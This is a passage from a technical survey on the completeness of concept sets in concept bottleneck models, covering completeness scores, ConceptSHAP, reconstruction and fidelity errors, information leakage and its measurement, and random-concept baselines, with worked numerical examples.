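The PyC Team also distinguish "completeness of the model", calculated from the CBM's concept scores, from "completeness of the data", calculated from the true concept values. Both concern the task label, but only completeness of the data matches the definition of completeness for a task, because leakage cannot affect it.

### One missing concept out of three

Suppose a label depends on three independent yes-or-no concepts, *A*, *B* and *C*, each true half the time. The concept set contains *A* and *B* but not *C*.

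If the label is "at least two of the three are true", *A* and *B* determine it whenever they agree, which is half the time. When they differ, the label depends on *C*, so a guess is right half the time. The best accuracy is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75, and the completeness score is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The remaining entropy is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits.

Now suppose the label is the XOR of the three concepts, so it is true when an odd number of them are true. Whatever the values of *A* and *B*, *C* can still make the label true or false. The best accuracy from *A* and *B* alone is therefore 0.5, the score is 0 and the full 1 bit of uncertainty remains. Yeh and colleagues give this example for any number of concepts, so a set with 99 of 100 necessary concepts can also score 0.

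| Concepts in the set | "At least two": accuracy | Score | Entropy left | XOR: accuracy | Score | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| *A* | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.81 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| *A*, *B* | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| *A*, *B*, *C* | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The score therefore doesn't show how many concepts are missing. With one concept missing, the score can be 0.5 or 0, and for the "at least two" label it is 0.5 whether one concept is missing or two. Adding *B* to *A* reduces the entropy from 0.81 to 0.5 bits but doesn't raise the accuracy, because no guess is more accurate than "the same as *A*". A developer who added concepts one at a time until the score stopped rising would stop too early with either label.

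### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues also used completeness to discover concepts, by searching for directions that give a high completeness score. Two further terms in the training objective keep each direction close to the patches that resemble it most and keep different directions apart, so that people can recognise the concepts.

They tested the method on artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours and positions. Only five of the shapes affected the 15 yes-or-no labels, through rules that included XOR. Each method had to find five concepts, and 20 graduate students judged the results. For every concept, a student saw the ten most similar patches and chose the shape they had in common. Each student assessed two of the five methods, so eight students assessed each method.

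With the completeness-based method, all eight identified all five relevant shapes. The averages for the other methods ranged from 2.75 to 3.875. These methods often found the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one concept or picked shapes that had no effect on the labels. This is good evidence that the completeness-based method can recover the right concepts when they are distinct objects and their number is known in advance, though neither is usually true of photographs.

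The method found 53 distinct concepts for a network that classified photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 90 per cent accuracy. One of them was grass, which was among the most important concepts for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. This shows how the two kinds of completeness differ. An explanation of a network that relies on grass would be incomplete without it, even though grass isn't part of what makes an animal a rabbit.

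The third test used film reviews and a network that classified them as positive or negative, also with 90 per cent accuracy. Concepts came from fragments of ten consecutive words, and four of them together had a completeness score of 0.97. If chance accuracy is 0.5, the four concepts allowed an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 0.89, one percentage point below the network's.

It is less surprising that so few concepts were enough, given that two consisted mostly of criticism and two mostly of praise, so they nearly restated the label. They show that the network responds to approving and disapproving phrases, but they don't show what reviewers liked or disliked about the films.

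### ConceptSHAP: dividing the score among concepts

A completeness score describes the whole set. To find out how much each concept contributes, Yeh and colleagues introduced ConceptSHAP, which applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For *m* concepts and a completeness score *η*, the share of concept *i* is:

*s*ᵢ = Σ [(*m* − |*S*| − 1)! |*S*|! / *m*!] × [*η*(*S* with *i*) − *η*(*S*)]

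The sum runs over every subset *S* of the other concepts, and |*S*| is the number of concepts in the subset. The formula gives the same result as adding the concepts one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the score rises when concept *i* joins.

With the "at least two" label, the first concept added raises the score by 0.5, the second adds nothing and the third adds 0.5. Each concept comes first, second and third equally often, so each gets (0.5 + 0 + 0.5)/3 = 1/3. With XOR, only the third concept raises the score, but each still gets 1/3. The shares depend on which concepts are in the set. If *C* is missing, *A* and *B* each get 0.25 for the "at least two" label and nothing for XOR.

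The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the completeness score of the full set.
- Symmetry: two concepts that always add the same amount get the same share.
- Dummy: a concept that never adds anything gets 0.
- Additivity: the shares for a weighted sum of two scores are the same weighted sum of the separate shares.

As a side effect, these conditions split the share between duplicate concepts. If a single concept explains everything, its share is 1. Adding an exact copy reduces the original's share to 0.5, although the network depends on that concept as much as before. Yeh and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the animal concepts before calculating the shares.

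An exact calculation requires a completeness score for every subset of concepts, and 53 concepts have about nine quadrillion subsets, so the researchers estimated the shares by regression. They also calculated separate shares for each class, using only that class's images, which is how they identified grass as important for the rabbit class.

The table gives the shares for the film reviews. Yeh and colleagues also added five fragments typical of one concept to the end of every test review and recorded the network's average output. Higher values are more positive, and the average for the original reviews was 0.516.

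| Typical words | ConceptSHAP share | Average output with fragments added |
|---|---|---|
| worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| not, too, even | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| like, love, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The shares add up to 0.90, but the efficiency condition requires a total of 0.97. The regression may account for the difference. More importantly, the concept with the largest share, which contains fragments such as "not" and "too", lowered the output much less than the one containing "worst" and "awful". Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder words help to identify weakly negative reviews, which the harsher words miss.

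A concept's share therefore measures how much information it adds, which can differ from the effect of changing it. If restaurants with good food usually have good service too, a service concept can help recover a network's ratings even if the network responds only to the food.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) introduced a dataset for measuring such effects directly. Crowdworkers rewrote each of 2,299 restaurant reviews so that only the food, service, noise or ambiance changed. One example changes "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" and keeps the description of the rude waiter. The change in a network's output between the two versions is the true effect of the concept, and a good explanation method should predict it.

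Abraham and colleagues tested several methods, including ConceptSHAP, which they adapted to produce values for individual reviews. Most of the methods couldn't beat a simple baseline that finds an existing review with the desired combination of food, service, noise and ambiance and compares the network's output for that review with its output for the original. This is evidence against using such methods to predict what a change in a concept would do, but not against using ConceptSHAP for its original purpose of dividing up a completeness score.

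### A formula for one yes-or-no concept

For a single concept with two values and a model with two possible predictions, the best accuracy has an exact formula. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, write both the concept *c* and the prediction *h* as +1 for yes and −1 for no:

*A*_concepts = ½ + ½ × (|E[*h*|*c* = 1]| × P(*c* = 1) + |E[*h*|*c* = −1]| × P(*c* = −1))

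E[*h*|*c* = 1] is the average prediction when the concept is present. It is close to 1 or −1 if the model nearly always gives the same answer, and 0 if the answers are evenly split. Feng and colleagues use the model's predictions instead of the true labels, so the formula measures completeness for the model.

Suppose that 40 of 100 X-rays show a bone spur. A network calls 36 of those severe, along with 15 of the other 60. With "severe" coded as 1 and "mild" as −1, the average prediction is (36 − 4)/40 = 0.8 with a spur and (15 − 45)/60 = −0.5 without one. The formula gives ½ + ½ × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.81. This matches a direct count, since guessing "severe" for every X-ray with a spur and "mild" for the rest agrees with the network on 36 + 45 = 81 X-rays. Always guessing "severe" would agree on 51, so the completeness score is (0.81 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) = 0.61.

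The formula also shows that a concept can contain information the score does not measure. Suppose a concept is present in 20 per cent of X-rays. The network grades 40 per cent of those as severe, but only 2.5 per cent of the others. The concept makes a severe grade 16 times as likely, yet "mild" is the better guess in both groups. The best accuracy is therefore 0.9 with or without the concept, so its completeness score is 0.

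Feng and colleagues describe completeness as a measure of whether concepts are sufficient for a prediction, as opposed to necessary. Being a cat, for example, is necessary for being a Persian cat but not sufficient. They link necessity to TCAV, an older method that measures how often a small step towards a concept in the activations would raise a class's score. Their proof applies only to an averaged version of TCAV, at the last layer of a network and under strict assumptions. Still, the contrast fits Yeh and colleagues' objection that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and be insufficient to explain the predictions.

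### From reconstruction error to completeness

Kůr and colleagues study completeness for concepts that an algorithm discovers inside a trained network, for example with a sparse autoencoder. An encoder turns the network's activations into concept scores, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the scores. The researchers define three errors, each a root mean squared difference over a set of inputs:

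- The reconstruction error is the difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.
- The fidelity error is the difference between the network's original outputs and the outputs that its upper layers produce from the rebuilt activations.
- The model completeness error is the smallest difference from the original outputs that any function of the concept scores could achieve.

They prove that these errors are related as follows:

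model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error

*L* is the Lipschitz constant of the upper layers, the largest factor by which they can magnify a difference between two sets of activations. If *L* is 3 and the reconstruction error is 0.2, the fidelity error is at most 0.6.

The left inequality holds because the decoder followed by the upper layers is a function of the concept scores, and the best such function can't do worse. It may do much better, because a decoder that rebuilt every activation at half its size could cause a large fidelity error even though the scores still contained all the information. The right inequality follows from the definition of *L*.

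Many discovery methods already try to minimise reconstruction error, and the chain shows that doing so also limits how incomplete the concepts can be for the network. But concepts with a large reconstruction error can still be complete if the decoder loses only details that the upper layers don't use.

Kůr and colleagues measured how close the errors come to these limits in ResNet-50, an image network, using five discovery methods and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its limit just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that the upper layers were not very sensitive to. At the earlier stage, errors in different parts of the image also partly cancelled each other out.

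The model completeness error is impossible to calculate exactly because it involves every possible function, so the researchers trained new functions to predict the network's outputs from the concept scores. These reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9 per cent. If no other function does much better, nearly all of the error came from information the concepts lacked rather than poor decoding.

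This measure is stricter than the completeness score in that it compares the outputs themselves, not just the accuracy of the top answer. If a reconstruction chose the same class as the original model for every image, but with 60 per cent confidence instead of 99 per cent, the completeness score would be 1 but the fidelity error would be well above 0. The model completeness error would also be well above 0, unless another function of the scores could restore the original confidence.

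None of the three errors depends on what the concepts mean. For example, ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations just before its final layer. The scores for 2,048 random directions would almost certainly be enough to rebuild those activations exactly, so all three errors would be 0, even though nobody could name the concepts. Yeh and colleagues note in their 2022 review that even one random direction gives scores that contain some information about the label.

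Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation in data, is a less extreme case. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under very strict assumptions, these directions maximise a score closely related to the completeness score. Yet in the experiment with shapes, students identified fewer than four of the five relevant shapes from PCA's concepts. Kůr and colleagues state that the meaning of concepts needs a separate evaluation.

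### Contributions that add up to the output

"Completeness" can also describe attributions, the contributions that an explanation assigns to individual concepts. Attributions are complete if they and a fixed baseline add up to the model's output. In the simplified knee model, the bone spur contributed 0.9 and the narrowing 0.4, which add up to the predicted grade of 1.3.

This property can hold even when the concepts are not enough for the task. The contributions in the knee model would still add up if the actual grade depended on a third finding that the model did not use.

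Nor do contributions always add up when the concepts are complete. Suppose that a model's output is spur × narrowing, so it is 1 only if both concepts are fully present, as they are in one X-ray. Kůr and colleagues consider three rules for assigning contributions, which give these results:

| Rule | Spur | Narrowing | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion: add the concept to an empty input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
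| Occlusion: remove the concept from the full input | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input: multiply the score by the output's sensitivity to it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two concepts determine the output completely, but none of the rules divides it correctly. The difference between the sum and the output is the additivity error. Kůr and colleagues show that all three rules agree and have no additivity error if the output is a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant, as it is when the decoder and the upper layers are both linear.

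Discovered concepts introduce another source of error, because their contributions explain the outputs from the rebuilt activations. If the network's original output is 2.0 and the rebuilt activations give 1.3, contributions that add up perfectly sum to 1.3, which is 0.7 below the original output. The attribution error, measured against the original outputs, is therefore at most the fidelity error plus the additivity error.

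With linear decoders, the attribution error in the ResNet-50 tests equaled the fidelity error, as the theory predicts. For a non-linear decoder, Kůr and colleagues calculate a limit on the error from how sharply the output can curve, but this limit was hundreds of times larger than the actual error. Such a limit is too loose to show whether the contributions can be trusted.

ConceptSHAP's efficiency condition also requires contributions to add up, but their total is a completeness score for a whole dataset, whereas attributions add up to one prediction.

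### Deleting and restoring concepts

In CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues measure output completeness by deleting concepts and by inserting them, or restoring them after deletion. They rank the concepts by importance separately for each class and delete a concept by setting it to zero. They summarise each test by the area under the accuracy curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. The result depends on how a model distributes its evidence among its concepts. Models that rely on a few concepts score highest, because their accuracy falls quickly when the most important ones are deleted and recovers quickly when those are restored.

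The table shows why this differs from having enough concepts. PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes. Even an oracle label predictor, given the true concept values, gets only about 12 per cent of the labels right, so the set is far from complete for the task.

| Model | Birds: accuracy | Birds: deletion area | PartImageNet: accuracy | PartImageNet: deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | 70% | 0.097 | 71% | 0.062 |
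| Concept embedding model | 73% | 0.465 | 75% | 0.502 |
| Minimal CBM | 74% | 0.114 | 72% | 0.089 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 72% | 0.088 | 9% | 0.010 |
| Stochastic CBM, global | 73% | 0.074 | 10% | 0.008 |
| Stochastic CBM, amortised | 73% | 0.071 | 10% | 0.010 |

The models have similar accuracy on the birds, so their deletion areas can be compared. The area for the concept embedding model is about five times that of the original CBM. Alshami and colleagues infer that the embedding model spreads its evidence over many concepts. That makes its explanations longer, but it doesn't mean the model lacks information.

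On PartImageNet, the three hard CBMs at the bottom of the table have by far the best deletion areas because their accuracy starts at about 10 per cent and cannot fall much further. Dividing each area by the model's accuracy removes this advantage, giving 0.08 to 0.11 for the hard models and 0.09 for the original CBM. The hard models come last on the insertion test, with areas of about 0.1 against 0.5 to 0.67 for the other models, because they cannot identify most of the classes even with all 40 concepts restored.

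## When hidden information makes a concept set look complete

Researchers often test whether a concept set is complete for a task by training a label predictor on a model's concept scores and measuring its accuracy. The predictor can use any information in the scores, including information that isn't part of the concepts, so this leakage can make the concept set look more complete than it is.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. In training, the model could learn to encode signs of spread in the grade score, for example by raising it slightly. Its recommendations would improve, and a developer might conclude that the biopsy concepts are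 enough to choose a treatment. A doctor who corrected the grade would unknowingly erase the hidden signal.

### Odd and even digits

Margeloiu and colleagues found signs of leakage in CBMs and suggested preventing it by training the concept predictor without the task labels. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, by Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, shows that leakage occurs even then.

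Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using only the concepts "is 4" and "is 5". Half the images were odd and half even, and none showed a 4 or a 5. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so a label predictor given their true values could only guess and would be right 50 per cent of the time. The researchers trained the concept predictor first, then trained a label predictor on its probabilities. That label predictor was right 69 per cent of the time.

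The concept predictor was trained without any 4s, so it can't have learned what one looks like. It could only learn to predict "no" for every image, though with slightly different probabilities. One image might get 0.001 and another 0.003, depending on its distance from the network's boundary between "no" and "yes". Rounding would turn both into 0, but the unrounded values roughly indicate where each image lies among the others. The "is 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction of greatest variation in the images, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86 per cent of the time.

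Another experiment in the same paper shows that apparent completeness can depend on the network's output layer. The inputs are points in a plane, the concepts are the three groups the points belong to, and the boundary between the two labels cuts across these groups. Guessing is right about 60 per cent of the time. The last column gives the completeness score from the previous section, with the network that sees the points directly as the reference.

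| Input to the label predictor | Accuracy | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 74.5% | 0.37 |
| Concept scores between 0 and 1 | 89.5% | 0.75 |
| Unbounded concept scores | 95.9% | 0.91 |
| The points themselves | 99.3% | 1 |

The first three rows use the same concepts, so the completeness of those concepts can't have changed. The unbounded scores do well because the concept predictor passed the label predictor a slightly distorted copy of the input. Each input is a point in a plane with two coordinates, and three scores for mutually exclusive groups amount to two independent numbers, so the scores can preserve both coordinates.

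### A missing concept in the decimals

Joint training, unlike the training in these experiments, also trains the concept predictor to help predict the label, so a missing concept has a stronger effect. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with the "at least two of three" label from the previous section, leaving out concept *C*.

Given the true values of *A* and *B*, the best available ranking orders cases by how many of the two are true. Both are true in half of the positive cases. Only one is true in the other half, where the label depends on *C*. Among the negative cases, half have neither true and half have one. A random positive case ranks above a random negative one in three of the four equally likely pairings and ties with it in the fourth. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is ¾ + ½ × ¼ = 0.875.

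A network trained on the true values of *A* and *B* reached exactly this AUC, with an accuracy of 75 per cent. That is the highest accuracy possible without *C*, because *C* decides the label in half of all cases and guessing gets half of those right. The paper gives the limit as about 83 per cent, on the assumption that two thirds of the information is available and half of the rest can be guessed. A jointly trained CBM with scores for *A* and *B* alone had an AUC of 0.999. Its accuracy stayed above 90 per cent whenever the weight λ on the concept loss was 0.1 or less, which would raise the completeness score from 0.5 to at least 0.8.

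The missing concept was in the other two scores. Their AUCs for *C* were 0.75 and 0.74, although *C* is independent of both *A* and *B*. Those values may look moderate, but they are close to the maximum for a score that still ranks its own concept well. Suppose the score for *A* takes these values:

| | *C* true | *C* false |
|---|---|---|
| *A* true | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| *A* false | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Rounding gives the correct value of *A* every time, and the four levels also determine *C*. Yet the AUC for *C* is only 0.75 because 0.8 ranks above 0.2, and 0.75 is the highest AUC for *C* that any score can reach if it ranks *A* perfectly.

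Mahinpei and colleagues also added a third score without a concept label, hoping that the model would store *C* there. They concluded that it did not do so consistently, since the score's AUC for *C* was 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs. But if the second number is a standard deviation, many runs must have had an AUC near 0 or 1. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, so the extra score probably did capture *C* in many runs, sometimes in reverse. The scores for *A* and *B* still had AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69 for *C*, compared with about 0.65 in a model with labelled scores for all three concepts.

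### Why training allows it

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss penalises a score for failing to predict its concept, not for containing other information. In principle, a single score could encode the whole input and still satisfy the concept loss. If the extra information helps predict the label, joint training rewards the model for keeping it.

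In one test, the label was the shape of an object in a computer-generated scene, and the only concepts were the object's colour and size. An ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM) identified the shape in 100 per cent of images. Two models that pass only hard (discrete) concept values to the label predictor identified it in 29.7 per cent, not much better than guessing among four shapes.

Before rounding, the scores of one of these hard models contained about as much information about the wall and floor colours as the ordinary CBM's scores did, although these colours were not among the concepts. Rounding must therefore have prevented much of this extra information from reaching the label predictor. Almudévar and colleagues propose a "minimal" CBM, which adds the missing penalty. Accuracy fell to 30.1 per cent with the strongest penalty but stayed at 100 per cent with the weakest.

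### The concepts-task leakage score

Parisini and colleagues measure how much extra information about the label a score contains. For a concept with true value *c* and score *ĉ*, their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is:

CTL = max(0, I(*ĉ*;*Y*)/H(*Y*) − I(*c*;*Y*)/H(*Y*))

The first fraction is the share of uncertainty about the label that the score removes, and the second is the share that the true concept removes. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts. It is 0 if no score removes more of this uncertainty than its true concept does.

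In the "at least two" task, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the true concept *A* lowers this to 0.81 bits, a reduction of 0.19. The four-level score in the table above reveals both *A* and *C*, so knowing the score lowers the entropy to 0.5 bits, a reduction of 0.5. The CTL for *A* is 0.5 − 0.19 = 0.31.

CTL measures each score separately, so it can miss information that is useful only when scores are combined. Suppose the label is the XOR of *A*, *B* and *C*. The four-level score for *A* and an accurate score for *B* together determine the label, whereas a label predictor given only the true values of *A* and *B* could do no better than chance. CTL is still 0, because neither score on its own carries any information about the label. The interconcept leakage score is also 0, because the two scores are independent.

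CTL predicted the effect of interventions fairly well. In the intervention tests that Parisini and colleagues also used for interconcept leakage, its correlation with the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on 3D shapes and was statistically significant on all eight datasets. The correlation was higher than that of the Oracle Impurity Score on all eight and that of interconcept leakage on seven. However, the models differed only in the weight of the concept loss and in whether they passed on probabilities or logits, so the tests don't show how well CTL ranks different architectures.

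Skirzyński and colleagues report a case where comparing architectures by CTL would mislead. An energy-based CBM had a CTL of 0.002, against 0.052 for an ordinary CBM and 0.108 for the worst model they tested. Its CTL was low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low CTL therefore means little unless the label depends on the concept scores.

### What makes leakage worse

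Parisini and colleagues used the two leakage scores to isolate several causes. Leakage was higher when the concept loss had little weight, and when the concept scores could express more than the concepts required, as logits can for a yes-or-no concept. Giving the concept loss more weight reduced leakage in models with soft concepts but never eliminated it. At weights of about 10 or more, some models failed to learn the task, and in others leakage rose again.

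To test the effect of missing concepts, some were removed from each of five datasets. The table shows how accurately labels could be predicted from the true concept values before and after the removal.

| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy with all concepts | Accuracy with those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 2 of 3 | 100% | 78.6% |
| dSprites | 3 of 5 | 100% | 74.9% |
| 3D shapes | 4 of 6 | 100% | 65.5% |
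| Birds | 22 of 112 | 100% | 83.6% |
| Skin lesions | 10 of 18 | 99.9% | 84.0% |

Researchers trained soft concept bottleneck models (CBMs) on full and reduced concept sets, with three different weights for the concept loss. The models with reduced sets leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the weight was low, they were also about as accurate as the models with full sets, so accuracy did not show that concepts were missing. Concept embedding models are an extreme case. On the bird data, their accuracy stays essentially the same after researchers remove up to 90 per cent of the 112 concepts, so by that measure about 11 concepts would be as complete as the full set.

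A label predictor that is too simple can have the same effect as a missing concept. If a linear predictor can't compute the label from the true concepts, joint training can distort the concept scores until it can. In 7 of 9 comparisons, Parisini and colleagues found more leakage on tasks that were supposed to be too complex for a linear predictor than on tasks that were not.

One of the three complex tasks is doubtful, though. Its label is true when *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ − *c*₁*c*₂ ≥ 2, and a linear predictor trained on the true concept values was right only 68.7 per cent of the time. For yes-or-no concepts, that rule is equivalent to *c*₁ + *c*₂ + 2*c*₃ ≥ 3, which a linear predictor with a constant term can compute perfectly, so the low accuracy must have another cause.

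### 40 concepts for 158 classes

Leakage can hide a very large gap in a concept set, as CBM-Bench shows with PartImageNet photographs. The dataset's 40 concepts are parts of 11 broad kinds of animal or object, such as "quadruped head" and "quadruped tail", so two four-legged species photographed with the same parts visible have identical concept values.

Eight yes-or-no concepts could in theory distinguish 158 classes, so 40 concepts are enough, and the problem is what they describe. If they revealed only which of 11 broad kinds an image showed, and all classes were equally common, the best strategy would be to always name the same class for each kind. This would be right for 11 of the 158 classes, or 7 per cent of the time. The concepts also show which parts are visible, which adds some information, so the oracle label predictor of Alshami and colleagues reached about 12 per cent.

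| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concept values | about 12% |
| Hard CBMs (three models) | 9–10% |
| Soft CBMs (three models) | 71–75% |
| Black-box baseline | 77% |

All six CBMs predicted the concepts with 98 or 99 per cent accuracy. The hard models predicted labels slightly less accurately than the true concept values would allow, as expected when a few concept predictions are wrong. The soft models were about six times as accurate as the true values allow, so most of their accuracy must come from other information they pass to the label predictor. Relative to the black-box baseline, the concept set's completeness score would be 0.97 if calculated from the best soft model and 0.15 if calculated from the true values.

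That best model is a concept embedding model, whose vectors can hold plenty of other information. But the original CBM reached 71 per cent while passing on only one number per concept. The minimal CBM reached 72 per cent, so its penalty was evidently too weak in this setting. Giving the concepts more weight in training reduced leakage on PartImageNet, but the original CBM still reached 71 per cent at the highest weight Alshami and colleagues tested.

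### Testing the concepts without the model's scores

Parisini and colleagues recommend testing the concepts before building a CBM by training several label predictors on the true concept values, starting with a linear one. Leakage can't affect these oracle predictors because they never receive a model's scores. If only the linear predictor does badly, it is too simple for the task. If even very flexible predictors do badly, the concept set is probably incomplete.

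The test requires every example to be labeled with the true value of every concept, and many concept sets lack these labels. A developer who gets concepts from a language model and scores from CLIP has no true concept values to train the oracle on.

Annotation errors can also lower the result. Suppose a diagnosis depends only on whether a knee has a bone spur, and the annotators are wrong about one X-ray in ten. An oracle label predictor would be right 90 per cent of the time, even though the concept is complete. A CBM could do better without leakage if it learned from many examples to recognise spurs more reliably than the annotators. Yes-or-no annotations also omit degrees, so a soft score for joint narrowing might contain legitimate information about how narrow the joint is.

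Results on the bird data depend heavily on the annotations. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares the dataset's two sets of labels, which agree on only about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs. The majority-vote labels are the same for every bird of a species, so an oracle label predictor can use them to identify the species every time. With the original labels for each photograph, the best predictor tested was right 37.5 per cent of the time, while widely used CBMs exceed 70 per cent.

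Saralajew and colleagues describe this value as the centre of a "reference band", not a strict maximum, because each photograph's labels come from a single crowdworker. Another experiment suggests that the labels explain only part of the difference. When they restricted a network so that each concept score depended on a small patch of the image, the accuracy that a predictor could get from the scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent, close to the oracle's result. Much of the information about the species had apparently come from outside the relevant part of the bird, although a small patch may also be too small to identify some concepts.

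CTL can miss the same problem when concepts are labelled by species. In CBM-Bench, hard CBMs showed almost no leakage on the birds and identified 72 or 73 per cent of them. The tests with altered birds suggested that these models recognise the species and then report its usual concepts. If so, CTL would measure no leakage, because the "true" concept values in the dataset contain the same information about the species. Saralajew and colleagues point out that making concepts hard doesn't remove leakage.

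*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a check that depends less on correct annotations. The researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images and then retrain the model. The shuffled labels keep their frequencies and correlations but have nothing to do with the images, so any accuracy above chance is leakage, as with the handwritten digits. Lf-CBM, which takes its concepts from a language model, leaked strongly in the paper's tests. The check shows what a type of model can do with meaningless concepts, so the same model might leak less when trained on proper ones.

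### Leakage as a sign of missing concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that leakage can be useful, because concept sets are usually incomplete in practice. Annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need, so a model that uses only its named concepts will be inaccurate. On the bird data, removing concepts harmed independently trained CBMs, which limit leakage, more than it harmed models that allow more of it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds well when people correct its concepts. This is a reasonable case for using such a model, but the model's accuracy is still not a valid measure of completeness, because the leakage makes up for what the named concepts lack.

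Leakage can also help developers detect missing concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing how well soft and hard concepts predict the label. If soft concepts do much better, the set may be irrelevant to the task, or its concepts may be too coarse, and experts can then replace or refine them. A developer can make this comparison without new annotations by rounding the scores and retraining the label predictor. On PartImageNet, the soft and hard models differ by more than 60 percentage points, and the oracle label predictor confirms that the concept set is far from complete.

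A difference in accuracy between soft and hard models is weaker evidence on its own, because rounding also discards legitimate information, such as the model's uncertainty about a concept. A small difference doesn't show that a concept set is complete, either. In CBM-Bench, the soft and hard models were about equally accurate on the birds, although the concept labels for individual photographs supported a much lower accuracy.

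## Other reasons a completeness score can mislead

A completeness score can be unreliable even without leakage. It also depends on the number of concepts, the label predictor, the number of images, the annotations, the baseline and the dataset. Changing any of these can change the score while the concepts keep the same meaning.

### More concepts than dimensions

In one common version of CLIP, each image vector has 512 entries. The scores for 512 words can be enough to recover the whole vector, even if the words have nothing to do with the image.

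Let *v* be an image vector with *d* entries, and let *t*ᵢ be the vector of word *i* in a bank of *d* words. Each score *s*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ · *v* is a linear equation in the entries of *v*, so *d* words give *d* equations for *d* unknowns. The equations have exactly one solution if the word vectors are linearly independent, which means that none is a weighted sum of the others. With the word vectors as the rows of a matrix *T*:

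*s* = *Tv*, so *v* = *T*⁻¹*s*

A linear probe computes *w* · *v* + *b* for each class. Substituting *v* = *T*⁻¹*s* gives (*wT*⁻¹) · *s* + *b*, which is a linear function of the scores, so a linear label predictor can give the same output as the linear probe for every image.

Suppose the nonsense words "yeoxs" and "hboxpfschan" have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). An image with the vector (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 on the first word and 0 on the second. Dividing the sum of the scores by 1.6 gives 0.6, and dividing their difference by 1.2 gives 0.8, so the entire image vector can be recovered from the two scores.

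Fewer words than dimensions can still come close. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a limit for *k* random directions used in place of words. If a linear classifier has the weights *w*, the best linear approximation from the *k* scores has an expected squared error of at most:

λ × (1 − *k*/*d*) × ‖*w*‖²

Here λ is the variance of the image vectors along the direction in which they vary most. With 256 random directions in a 512-dimensional space, the limit is half of λ‖*w*‖², and with 512 or more the error is zero.

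Even fewer directions may be enough, because image vectors may occupy only a small part of the space. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that *m* random directions are almost certainly enough for exact recovery if all the vectors lie in an *m*-dimensional subspace. On CIFAR-100, they found that CBMs with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than CBMs with the same number of random directions.

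#### Random words and random boundaries

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3's descriptions of birds with phrases of one to five random English words. With 512 phrases, the random ones worked as well as the descriptions, and halving their number reduced accuracy only a little. With 64, their accuracy dropped sharply. Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" did better than random ones in small numbers but worse in large numbers, presumably because their vectors are so similar that each new phrase adds little information.

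In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained linear CBMs on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, using as concepts either random strings of letters or words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "emperors" and "mancipatio". Both concept sets gave more than 85 per cent accuracy, against 91.3 per cent for a linear probe. Guessing is right 1 per cent of the time, so either set would have a completeness score of at least (0.85 − 0.01)/(0.913 − 0.01) = 0.93.

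Meaningless hard concepts can be informative too. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues used the task of telling odd digits from even ones among handwritten 0s, 1s, 6s and 7s. They defined each concept by a random hyperplane, so that an image had the concept if a weighted sum of its pixel values, with random weights between 0 and 1, fell below a random threshold.

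| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
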